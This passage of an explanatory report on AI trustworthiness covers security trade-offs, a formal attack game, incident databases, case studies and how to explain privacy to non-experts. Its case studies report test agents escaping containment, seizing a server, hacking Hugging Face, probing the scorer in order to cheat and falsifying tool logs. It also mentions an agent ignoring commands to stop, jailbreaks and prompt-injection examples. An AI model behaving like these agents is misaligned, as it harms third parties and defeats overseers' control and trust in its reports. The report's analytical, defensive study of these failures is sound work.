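B is more robust than C and leaks less, so the bank can reject C without deciding which property matters more. A is more robust than B, but an attacker can identify twice as many of its training records as of B's. The choice between A and B depends on whether fraud or leakage would do more harm, which the plot can't show. If the bank had tested only robustness, it would have chosen A without noticing that it leaks more.

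Adding another measure can change the result. If C gets 98% of ordinary payments right and A and B get 95%, C is no longer dominated. With many measures, a plot may rule out few options.

The points also depend on how good the attacks are. If a better membership attack identified 5% of B's records, A would dominate B. This is realistic, because Smith and colleagues found the largest increases in leakage among the defences that had reported the strongest privacy. Each measure therefore needs its own adaptive attack. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that joint evaluation makes testing take more resources.

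Vassilev says in his slides that it is impossible to maximise all the properties of trustworthy AI at once. The NIST report says only that it may not be possible, and calls the full set of trade-offs an open research problem. The report's claim fits the evidence better, since limiting the influence of each record can help both privacy and integrity.

### Why secure parts can make an insecure system

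A system can fail even if each of its parts meets its own requirement. For example, if payments above $1,000 need approval, an assistant under an attacker's influence could make ten payments of $999 without breaking the rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in Conseca, a defence that checks an agent's proposed actions one at a time. A hijacked planning model could split a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check.

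Parts can also fail together. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Testing each detector separately can't distinguish these cases.

Other failures come from outside the model. Papernot points out that a model can be no more secure than the computer that hosts it, and that a processor may leak the data the model handles. Vassilev warns in his slides that several common model file formats allow hidden code to run when software loads the file. A bank could download a model with harmless weights and still let an attacker into its network through code hidden in the file.

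### One game for several properties

Cryptographers often define security as a game between a system and an attacker. Villa and colleagues do this for AI systems, using one game for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its central element is φ, a rule that judges a prompt, its context and the system's result together. It returns 1 if the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. The game runs as follows:

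1. The system trains on its data, in one or more rounds. If the rules allow poisoning, the attacker may replace the data.
2. The attacker may receive the weights, or permission to query the model, depending on the rules.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt and, if the rules allow injection, the context.
4. The system produces a result. The attacker wins if φ returns 0, unless a second rule, ψ, classes the win as trivial.

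If p is the probability of an acceptable result without an attack, then:

attacker's advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

Suppose the bank's assistant fails 5% of the time without an attack, and an attacker can make it fail 30% of the time. The attacker's advantage is the difference, 25 percentage points. A leaked account number, a false balance and an empty reply would all count as failures.

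This framework requires testers to state what the attacker can do, and it allows some proofs about combined systems. Villa and colleagues consider a system in which one model proposes answers and another filters them. If the first model fails its requirement in at most 3% of attacks and the filter fails in at most 2%, the combination fails in at most 5%. But a good enough filter may not exist. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a malicious model can hide harmful messages from any efficient filter. Villa and colleagues reply that such a model would already fail their requirement that a model behave acceptably when it isn't under attack.

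They also claim that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential fundamentally conflict with usefulness. Their proof considers a classifier that learns to label cats and dogs from n images. Swapping the label on one image changes the probability of a given answer by at most 2ε, where ε is now the attacker's advantage over a coin flip in guessing which label the training data contained. After n swaps, the classifier should give the opposite answers, so its accuracy can be at most:

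½ + nε

With 1,000 images and ε = 0.0001, accuracy can't exceed 60%. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 150%, so it imposes no limit. VaultGemma's guarantee allows an advantage of up to 0.38, so two records are enough to remove the limit. The proof therefore shows a conflict only with differential privacy far stricter than developers use.

A larger difficulty, which Villa and colleagues acknowledge, is that φ is "not implementable". People have to decide what is useful or harmful, and users, developers and regulators may disagree. Two reviewers who judge the same replies differently will calculate different advantages for the same attack. People must also define ψ. In the paper's example, an attacker trains a model to say that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can. That win is trivial, but other cases of poisoning are harder to distinguish from ordinary teaching.

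The game also covers only a single result. Membership inference may combine many answers that are each harmless, so a φ applied to one answer could miss the leak. A correct answer that arrives an hour late would also pass, unless the definition of a result includes its timing. Controllability is missing because the game has no move in which an employee stops or corrects the assistant.

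## What cases of failure show about the four properties

Games and laboratory tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to include. People who investigate real failures can also find ones that nobody expected, such as an alarm that staff looked into and then set aside.

### How a case study is made

If the bank's assistant releases a held payment to a thief, investigators first secure the evidence, such as the chat log, the record of tool calls and the system prompt in use that day. They use this to build a timeline, which should show when the money left, when somebody noticed and when staff stopped the assistant.

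They then look for causes by asking, for each event, whether the loss would have happened without it. The thief wrote an instruction in a reference field, the assistant followed it, and the payment tool didn't ask the customer to confirm. If any one of these hadn't happened, the money wouldn't have been lost. The investigators also name the property that failed, here the integrity of the assistant's instructions, and check whether the bank's response addresses the causes. For example, if the bank only closes the thief's account, another thief can do the same thing.

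An agent's reasoning can be part of the evidence in an investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. METR also wants them to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would address that. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

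### Two public collections of cases

The AI Incident Database collects incidents, which the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines as alleged harms or near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record public allegations and don't rule on every factual claim. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) separates incidents from issues, which are risks that nobody has yet seen realised.

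*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618. Many of these have little to do with the security of an AI system. The largest group, with 27 entries, covers scams and impersonation, in which the software usually does what the scammer wants. Only 11 entries fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, a user reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens with a prompt in Morse code. In another, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta research director despite her commands to stop.

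ATLAS, from the American nonprofit MITRE, is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) explains that ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security researchers, so a case study doesn't have to involve a real victim. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting.

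ATLAS contained 42 case studies and 84 techniques in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE (2026) reported in May that one of its projects had contributed more than 20 case studies, some of which may be among those 42.

The admission rules determine which cases a reader will find. A fatal car accident with no attacker belongs in the AI Incident Database but not in ATLAS, while EchoLeak, which has no known victim, fits ATLAS better. The rules also affect the totals. An OECD monitor, which draws on news reports and includes hazards as well as incidents, listed about 17,600 entries in September 2026, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total.

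### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The main first-hand evidence is *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a post by Microsoft vice-president Peter Lee. Lee wrote that the company had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a "critical oversight" that let a group of people exploit a vulnerability in a coordinated attack.

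Lee didn't say what the vulnerability was. Press reports pointed to a "repeat after me" command that made Tay post whatever a user typed. Tay also adapted to its conversations, so it may have repeated some of the offensive messages and learned others. Microsoft could have prevented the repetition by removing the command. Learning the messages would be a case of poisoning, in which the attackers reached the training data by using the product, as the gang did with the bank's fraud classifier.

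Integrity failed in both cases because strangers decided what Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted. Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. The company could not let users influence Tay without also letting hostile users do so, and the only quick remedy was to withdraw it.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of the companies involved, had the car's data and a video of the operator, and published its report in 2019.

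The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to prevent unnecessary emergency stops. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

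Drivers usually need several seconds to take over, so the alert came too late to help. The operator could have seen Herzberg without an alert, but she was looking at her phone for much of the trip. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one months earlier, and its system disabled the car maker's emergency braking when the system was driving.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Robustness failed first, when a person crossed where the designers expected nobody to cross, and then the handover to the operator failed. Uber afterwards removed the delay, kept the car maker's braking active and put a second person back in the car.

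These changes address the causes well, but prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case closely fits Green's warning that human oversight can shift blame to the overseer.

### The ChatGPT bug

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline, and four days later it explained the cause in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023). The fault may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

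OpenAI's software kept a set of open connections to a cache of user data. Because of a bug in an open-source library, if the software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could remain in the connection, and the next request to use that connection might receive it. A server change that OpenAI made that morning sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, so the previously rare fault became common.

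Confidentiality failed even though the model worked correctly. Tests for membership inference or extraction would not have detected the leak, because the data did not come from the model's weights. The bank's rule of fetching only the logged-in customer's records could fail in the same way if the software requested the right record but received the wrong one. OpenAI repaired the library and added a check that the returned data belongs to the user who requested it, which would also catch other bugs with the same effect.

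### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, with an instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic.

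The integrity of the instructions failed, but the model's weights stayed the same. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they avoided the review, so outsiders can't tell whether one employee acted alone.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders notice some changes, provided that the published text is the one in use. But in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages over about 16 hours. This time xAI blamed an update to other code that supplied the bot with unwanted instructions. The company had guarded the prompt more closely than the software around it.

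### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards of its public products, to measure their full ability. Some of the agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two main sources, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by outside researchers. The second is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, who come from METR and another research group, Redwood Research. OpenAI's report gives this timeline:

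| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents that lack a file for their task leave notes for one another on an internal server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an internal team notices the notes and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that agents had gained administrator control of it |
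| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in and stop the tests |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after reaching the first of these workers. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

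OpenAI names several causes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating. The agents also shared a server whose software had flaws that nobody knew about, and they found login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet.

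The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI apparently hadn't built such a check, in which case the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. If the outside researchers are right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues give more detailed evidence, with messages and reasoning from individual agents.

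Controllability failed, though OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time. In ISO/IEC's terms, the system could still carry out instructions, but the people in charge didn't know enough about its state to give the right ones. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand on 5 July that the agents were communicating, or how much this mattered. Containment, which should have limited the harm from such a mistake, also failed.

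OpenAI has since removed the server from that research environment, shut down the main model and extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An early test of this rule came on 20 September, when another agent got past its network restrictions. Detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the run still took hours. The agents' behaviour also remained a problem, since OpenAI soon afterwards shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for not staying reliably within scope.

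### The cases compared

| Case | Main property that failed | Also affected | Attacker | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Integrity | Availability | Coordinated users | Strangers could determine what the bot posted |
| Tempe, 2018 | Robustness and handover | Physical safety | None | Unexpected pedestrian, delayed braking, distracted operator |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Confidentiality | Availability | None | Bug in a software library |
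| Grok, 2025 | Integrity | Reliability of its answers | Unnamed person with access | Somebody got round the review |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Controllability and containment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | OpenAI's own agents | Unsolvable tasks, persistence, weak isolation, missed warnings |

Several properties often fail together. At Hugging Face, private data leaked because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The same agents had earlier overloaded OpenAI's internal server until it became unavailable. In Tempe, the car's failure to recognise a pedestrian would have mattered less if the handover had worked. An investigator who stops at the first failed property may therefore miss the measure that would have prevented the harm.

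Ordinary faults also caused much of the damage. A library bug, a review that somebody could bypass and exposed credentials can occur in systems without machine learning. Machine learning made some of these faults worse, because the July agents spent days searching for weaknesses and shared what they found.

Outsiders attacked Tay, but nobody attacked Uber's car or ChatGPT, and no human directed the July agents to break into Hugging Face. *Odyssey*, a MITRE report on machine-learning security (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), sorts the consequences of attacks into violations of integrity, availability and confidentiality. This scheme fits Tay, but it has no category for the Uber case, in which the safety operator wasn't watching the road. Companies that look only for attackers will miss such failures.

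### What cases can't establish

Five cases can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens. Even large collections can't show how often failures happen. Atherton warns that clusters in the AI Incident Database partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After noticing manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier incidents. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. A similar search elsewhere might have produced a similar cluster.

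Some failures at companies never reach a database. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that strangers had left exposed. OpenAI described this in its August report, after the much larger July break-in had brought investigators to its research environment. Without that break-in, the public might never have heard of the May incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses ways to get such cases reported, including reports of near misses, voluntary channels and thresholds above which reporting is mandatory. These measures would reduce selection bias but not remove it, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it.

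Another advantage of aviation is that it counts the flights on which nothing went wrong. The AI Incident Database notes that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody has a comparable count of the uses of AI systems. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third, but anyone who sees only the incidents will think that AI has become more dangerous. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can't replace a count of uses, because more articles about share prices would also lower it.

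The Hugging Face case is unusual because the total number of agents is roughly known. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, and about 1,200 joined the message board. Most agents didn't take part, though many may never have found the board.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. That criticism is fair for 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over a server. The alert of 27 June is harder to judge, because it concerned network scanning during a hacking test. If staff saw 200 such alerts a month and only one was serious, stopping the test every time would be a mistake in 199 cases. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts were harmless.

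OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved its searches after studying the incident and knew what to look for. The same monitoring may miss a different attack. Staff also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July and the tests still went on, so a missing alert wasn't the main problem.

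### Who tells the story

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are the main sources on their own failures with Tay, ChatGPT and Grok, and each had reasons to describe the cause as narrow and the repair as complete. In the headline of its first post about the July break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that it and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", but not that one company's agents had broken into the other's systems.

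The NTSB did not need Uber's permission to publish its investigation of the company. Wijk and colleagues had much less freedom at OpenAI, where they spent six days and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned changes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions.

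The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents because most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the access that the NTSB gets. This criticism is justified for the questions that OpenAI ruled out. But the researchers could still examine the attacking agents' motive, and they contradicted the company about it.

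OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Both can be true if the graders and monitors read a different log. The discrepancy shows why investigators should ask whether the system they are investigating could have altered the evidence.

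A company's account can still be good evidence, particularly when it makes the company look bad. OpenAI, for example, had little to gain from inventing the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. Its claims that the new safeguards would have worked deserve more doubt until outsiders have tested those safeguards.

### Whether real attackers use researchers' methods

Much research on robustness assumes an attacker who calculates how to change each pixel of an image. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. They cite the phishing pages with cropped, masked and blurred images as part of their evidence, and ask researchers to define threat models more precisely and consider what an attack costs.

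The five cases mostly support the view that attackers have no reason to calculate gradients when simpler methods achieve their aim. Tay's attackers typed messages, and whoever changed Grok's prompt edited text. Winder and colleagues give a similar example from Tumblr, which began to filter adult content automatically in December 2018. Some users got their posts past the filter by adding harmless, unrelated material.

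But known cases are weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, because such attacks are also harder to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence is therefore better for detected attacks than for undetected ones. A bank that misses a fraud may never learn whether the thief used guesswork or a copy of its classifier, and the victims of a well-made backdoor may not know there is anything to report.

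Their argument also depends on costs, which can fall. The July agents found and exploited flaws that the server's developers didn't know about, work that would have needed skilled people. Like human intruders, they still used exposed credentials and software faults rather than attacking the mathematics of a model. Cheap expert labour may therefore increase conventional attacks first, and a bank can use conventional protection against those.

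For language models, the attacks that researchers study are already closer to those used in practice. Planted instructions are a major subject of research, and anyone who can write a sentence can try them. The AI Incident Database lists a petition to a Brazilian labour court in which somebody reportedly hid instructions meant to manipulate the court's AI system.

The bank should therefore start with exposed passwords, excessive permissions and unanswered alerts. It still has reason to test its fraud classifier with calculated attacks. A thief learns whether each payment he attempts is accepted, so he can keep adjusting the amount and timing until one goes through, without calculating any gradients. A calculated attack shows the bank which adjustments would work before the thief finds them.

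## Explaining the four properties to people without technical training

The person who approves the money for such tests at the bank may be a manager who has never trained a model. Customers who share their data and officials who inspect the bank also have to rely on explanations. Some of the most detailed evidence on how people understand such explanations comes from studies of differential privacy.

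### What people expect of differential privacy

Organisations can apply differential privacy at two points. In the local model, a customer's phone adds noise to her data before sending it. In the central model, the organisation collects the exact data and adds noise only to the results it releases. A hacker who breaks into the organisation's database finds noisy data in the local model but exact records in the central one. If the bank trained its fraud classifier with differential privacy, it would be using the central model, because it would still hold every payment record.

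For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic works. Most didn't distinguish between the two models. The researchers condensed them into six typical descriptions and ran two surveys of American online workers. Respondents imagined that a campaign for pay transparency had asked for their salary, or that a medical non-profit had asked for their health records.

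In the first survey, 1,216 people chose which leaks they would want to understand before sharing their data. About 60% chose the data passing to another organisation, 52% chose hackers and 41% chose published graphs. Of the six leaks listed, published graphs are the only one that both models normally prevent, so the central model mainly protects against a leak that most respondents didn't choose.

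People who asked about hackers became more willing to share as the stated risk fell. For court orders and sharing with third parties, a low stated risk made people no more willing to share than a high one, and only a promise of no risk made a significant difference.

In the second survey, 1,208 people read one of the six descriptions or none, and then judged whether each leak could happen. One description included the claim that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". People who read it had 2.58 times the odds of believing that hackers couldn't get the data, which is false in the central model. If one person in five believed this without a description, about two in five would believe it after reading that one.

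Respondents were right about roughly half of the leaks under the central model and fewer than half under the local one. None of the descriptions made them significantly more willing to share, perhaps because few people happened to read a description that dealt with the leaks they cared about. An earlier study found that differential privacy did increase willingness to share, but it excluded people who twice failed a question about the description. People may therefore value the protection once they understand it, but one sentence of advertising isn't enough for them to understand it.

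*Models Matter* (2024) addresses this problem with labels, diagrams and metaphors that show which attackers each model protects against. The bank could explain its own protection in two sentences: "The finished model reveals very little about whether your payments were in its training data. Our staff, and anyone who breaks into our computers, could still see those payments."

### Odds, examples and metaphors

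Customers still can't tell from "very little" how strong the protection is. The number that sets its strength, ε, has no unit and means nothing to most people. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested ways of expressing ε on 963 people in the United States.

In their scenario, a company asks employees whether their manager supports them. One employee wants to answer "no" but fears retaliation. The company adds noise to the number of "no" answers before reporting it to the manager, who knows that everyone else answered "yes". The true number is therefore 0 or 1, and the manager suspects the employee if the reported number is above 0.5. With the type of noise in the study, the chance that noise alone pushes a true 0 above 0.5 is:

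½ × e^(−ε/2)

For ε = 2, this is about 18%. The explanation gives the odds as a number of possible reports out of 100:

| ε | Reports that make the manager suspect a "no" if the employee stays out | The same if the employee answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some participants read these odds, some read them and also saw them as a grid of 100 icons, and others saw five sample reports for each choice. They then answered two true-or-false questions about what the manager would probably conclude. Compared with people who saw sample reports, those who read only the odds scored 0.57 points higher out of two, and those who also saw the icons scored 0.71 points higher. The test somewhat favoured the odds, because the questions were about the same comparison that the odds express.

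Yet the people who saw sample reports were the most willing to share their data. Their odds of sharing were nearly four times those of people who read a standard description without ε. A supplier can therefore win trust with an explanation that people don't understand, so sales are poor evidence of understanding. Asking people whether they understand isn't much better, because none of the new explanations, including those based on odds, made participants significantly more confident in their understanding than the standard description did.

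Metaphors avoid numbers but bring in features of their own. Karegar, Alaqra and Fischer-Hübner (2022) call these features "conceptual baggage" in *Exploring User-Suitable Metaphors for Differentially Private Data Analyses*. They interviewed 30 people in Europe, mostly young, and excluded anyone with a background in engineering or computing. Ten of them compared two metaphors for the local model of differential privacy. One was a photograph that became more pixelated as the noise increased. The other was a spinner that decides whether an app reports a person's true answer to a yes-or-no question. If it doesn't, a second spin chooses the answer.

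If both spins are fifty-fifty, a person whose true answer is "no" will still show up as a "yes" a quarter of the time, so nobody can be sure that any particular "yes" is true.

Most of the ten found the photograph easier to understand, and it made it clearer to them that more noise makes the results less accurate. But unlike the spinner, the photograph also led people to think that someone could remove the noise and recover the original. Several took the photograph literally, and when the interviewer asked how the method would work on numbers, they talked about blurring them.

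For the central model, participants saw a picture that combined many users' selfies, and some thought that combining them protected users enough. Karegar and colleagues suggest adding a person with a spot on the lips, which stays visible in the combined picture until noise hides it. They could suggest this change only because they had asked participants what might still go wrong. If they had asked only which picture was easier to understand, the pixelated photograph would have seemed successful.

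### What practitioners and users misunderstand

A technical education doesn't prevent such misunderstandings. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 people who worked with machine learning at small European companies. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. The participants drew their systems and marked where an attacker might strike.

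Many of them confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary break-ins, even though nine of the 14 who described their education had doctorates. One thought that fooling a model would require knowing which keys the company used. Another thought that membership inference required breaking into the company's computers, but an attacker may need only the model's answers. Seven of the 15 doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability, and four thought the threat was somebody else's responsibility.

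A buyer who asks such a supplier about membership inference may therefore hear about encryption and passwords, and neither may notice that the question hasn't been answered. The practitioners did describe whole workflows, often with several models, which is a better picture than much of the research gives, since researchers tend to study one model by itself.

Ordinary users also misunderstand other things about chatbots. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which people assumed that chatbots work like search engines, didn't know that models can memorise training data, and misunderstood what opting out of training would do. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed people who use chatbots at least weekly and found that some had shared passwords with them. A quarter of respondents had tried jailbreaking out of curiosity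 or for fun, so a warning about "jailbreakers" may describe some of the bank's own customers.

People who use agents also need to know when to look more closely. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed first-time users, who worked out what an agent does from its results because the products gave them few clear cues. Some typed only the first step of a task, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that professional developers sometimes take test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

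The evidence on controllability is thin. The studies show how people supervise agents (two cover only programming), but none tests how to explain a stop button or a handover to an official. They do suggest that a supplier's assurance of "human review" needs to be supported by a number, such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Explanations for experts can mislead too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns his fellow security professionals against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, as many of them do. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. His example of prompt injection is a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the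 model to approve it for an interview.

The comparison explains the cause well, because in both cases a system treats a stranger's data as an instruction. The history of database attacks is also useful, because David C fears that companies will repeat it with language models. Companies built databases into their websites before protecting them, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made the flaw rare only after years of leaks.

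Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people about how it can be fixed. Developers can eliminate SQL injection with parameterised queries, which set the command before the user's text goes in. A language model has no boundary between instructions and data for such a fix to enforce. People who hear the comparison will still expect an equivalent fix, and may pay for a product that claims to supply it. David C warns readers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

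He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting the harm it can do. He also passes on a plain version of Biba's rule, that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

This correction is more useful to a buyer than the original comparison because it leads them to ask "What happens when it fails?" instead of "Have you fixed it?" But the comparison to a human deputy can also mislead, since a person who falls for a trick may be more careful next time, while a model can fall for the same one on every run. The post also describes the risk inconsistently, as one that "can't be mitigated" in one place and "may never be totally mitigated" in another. The second version is better supported, because designs such as CaMeL, which the post cites,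 can keep planted text from choosing a system's actions, though the system may then complete fewer tasks.

The post's advice amounts to a question that the bank's manager can ask any supplier without knowing what a parameterised query is: what is the worst thing a stranger could do with the tools this assistant has? For the bank's assistant, the answer includes releasing a held payment.

### A sentence, a question and an analogy for each property

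| Property | Plain sentence | Question for a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system still gets the answer right when someone tampers with what it receives, or when it meets something unfamiliar. | Which changes did you test, and did the testers know how your defences work? |
| Confidentiality | Nobody can use the system to find out things they have no right to know. | Whose data does the system learn from or handle, and who can still see it when your protection works as planned? |
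| Integrity | Nobody can change what the system learns or does without permission. | Who could add material to the training data, and how would you find out if some of it was planted? |
| Controllability | The right people can see what the system is doing and can stop or correct it in time. | When did your staff last stop it in a test, and how long did that take from the first wrong action? |

A robust classifier is like a cashier who recognises a banknote even when it is crumpled or stained. The analogy is imperfect because this damage is visible and happens by chance, whereas an attacker can deliberately search for changes that fool an image classifier but that no person would notice. A manager therefore can't tell by looking at an altered image whether the classifier will label it correctly.

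To understand confidentiality, the manager could picture a former employee with a good memory, who can repeat what he read in the filing cabinet even after it's locked. But he knows what he remembers and can decide to keep quiet, whereas developers usually can't find where a model stores a particular record. A thief can also copy the model, which isn't possible with an employee.

If the supplier's answer includes differential privacy, the buyer should ask for its settings. The experts in *We Need a Standard* (2025) agreed that a privacy label should state ε and δ, and one said ε helps compare different kinds of differential privacy. These settings are useful to the bank's specialists, but the manager would learn more from the odds out of 100, along with what the supplier counts as one record.

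The seal on a medicine bottle is a good analogy for a digital signature on a model. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened the bottle since it left the factory, but not that the ingredients were clean. Similarly, a valid signature doesn't rule out poisoned training data. The analogy can mislead people if they conclude that testing would reliably reveal the poisoning, as it might in a laboratory. A chemist can test a pill for known poisons, but a tester who doesn't know what triggers a backdoor may never find the backdoor.

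Controllability resembles a driving instructor's second brake pedal. The instructor watches the same road as the learner, and stopping the car usually prevents further harm. But an employee who oversees the bank's assistant may be responsible for hundreds of chats at once, and pressing "stop" doesn't bring back money already sent. The supplier's answer should therefore include how long somebody took to notice the problem, as well as how long the assistant took to stop after the button was pressed.

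### Rewriting a robustness figure

If a supplier advertises an image classifier with "75% robust accuracy", the figure means that the classifier correctly labelled 75% of test images under a specified kind of attack. A manager might misread it as meaning that the product defeats three attacks out of four, or that a quarter of its everyday answers are wrong.

The first improvement is to count things instead of giving a percentage, and to name what the testers counted: 75 of 100 small test images. Next comes the result without an attack, which for the most robust model on the best-known track of the RobustBench leaderboard is about 94. It should have the same denominator, because, as Nanayakkara and colleagues note, people may judge 1 in 10 to be less likely than 10 in 100. Finally, the sentence has to make clear that the figure applies to a particular kind of attack:

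*Of 100 small test images, the model reads about 94 correctly when nobody has touched them and 75 after a specified kind of tampering.*

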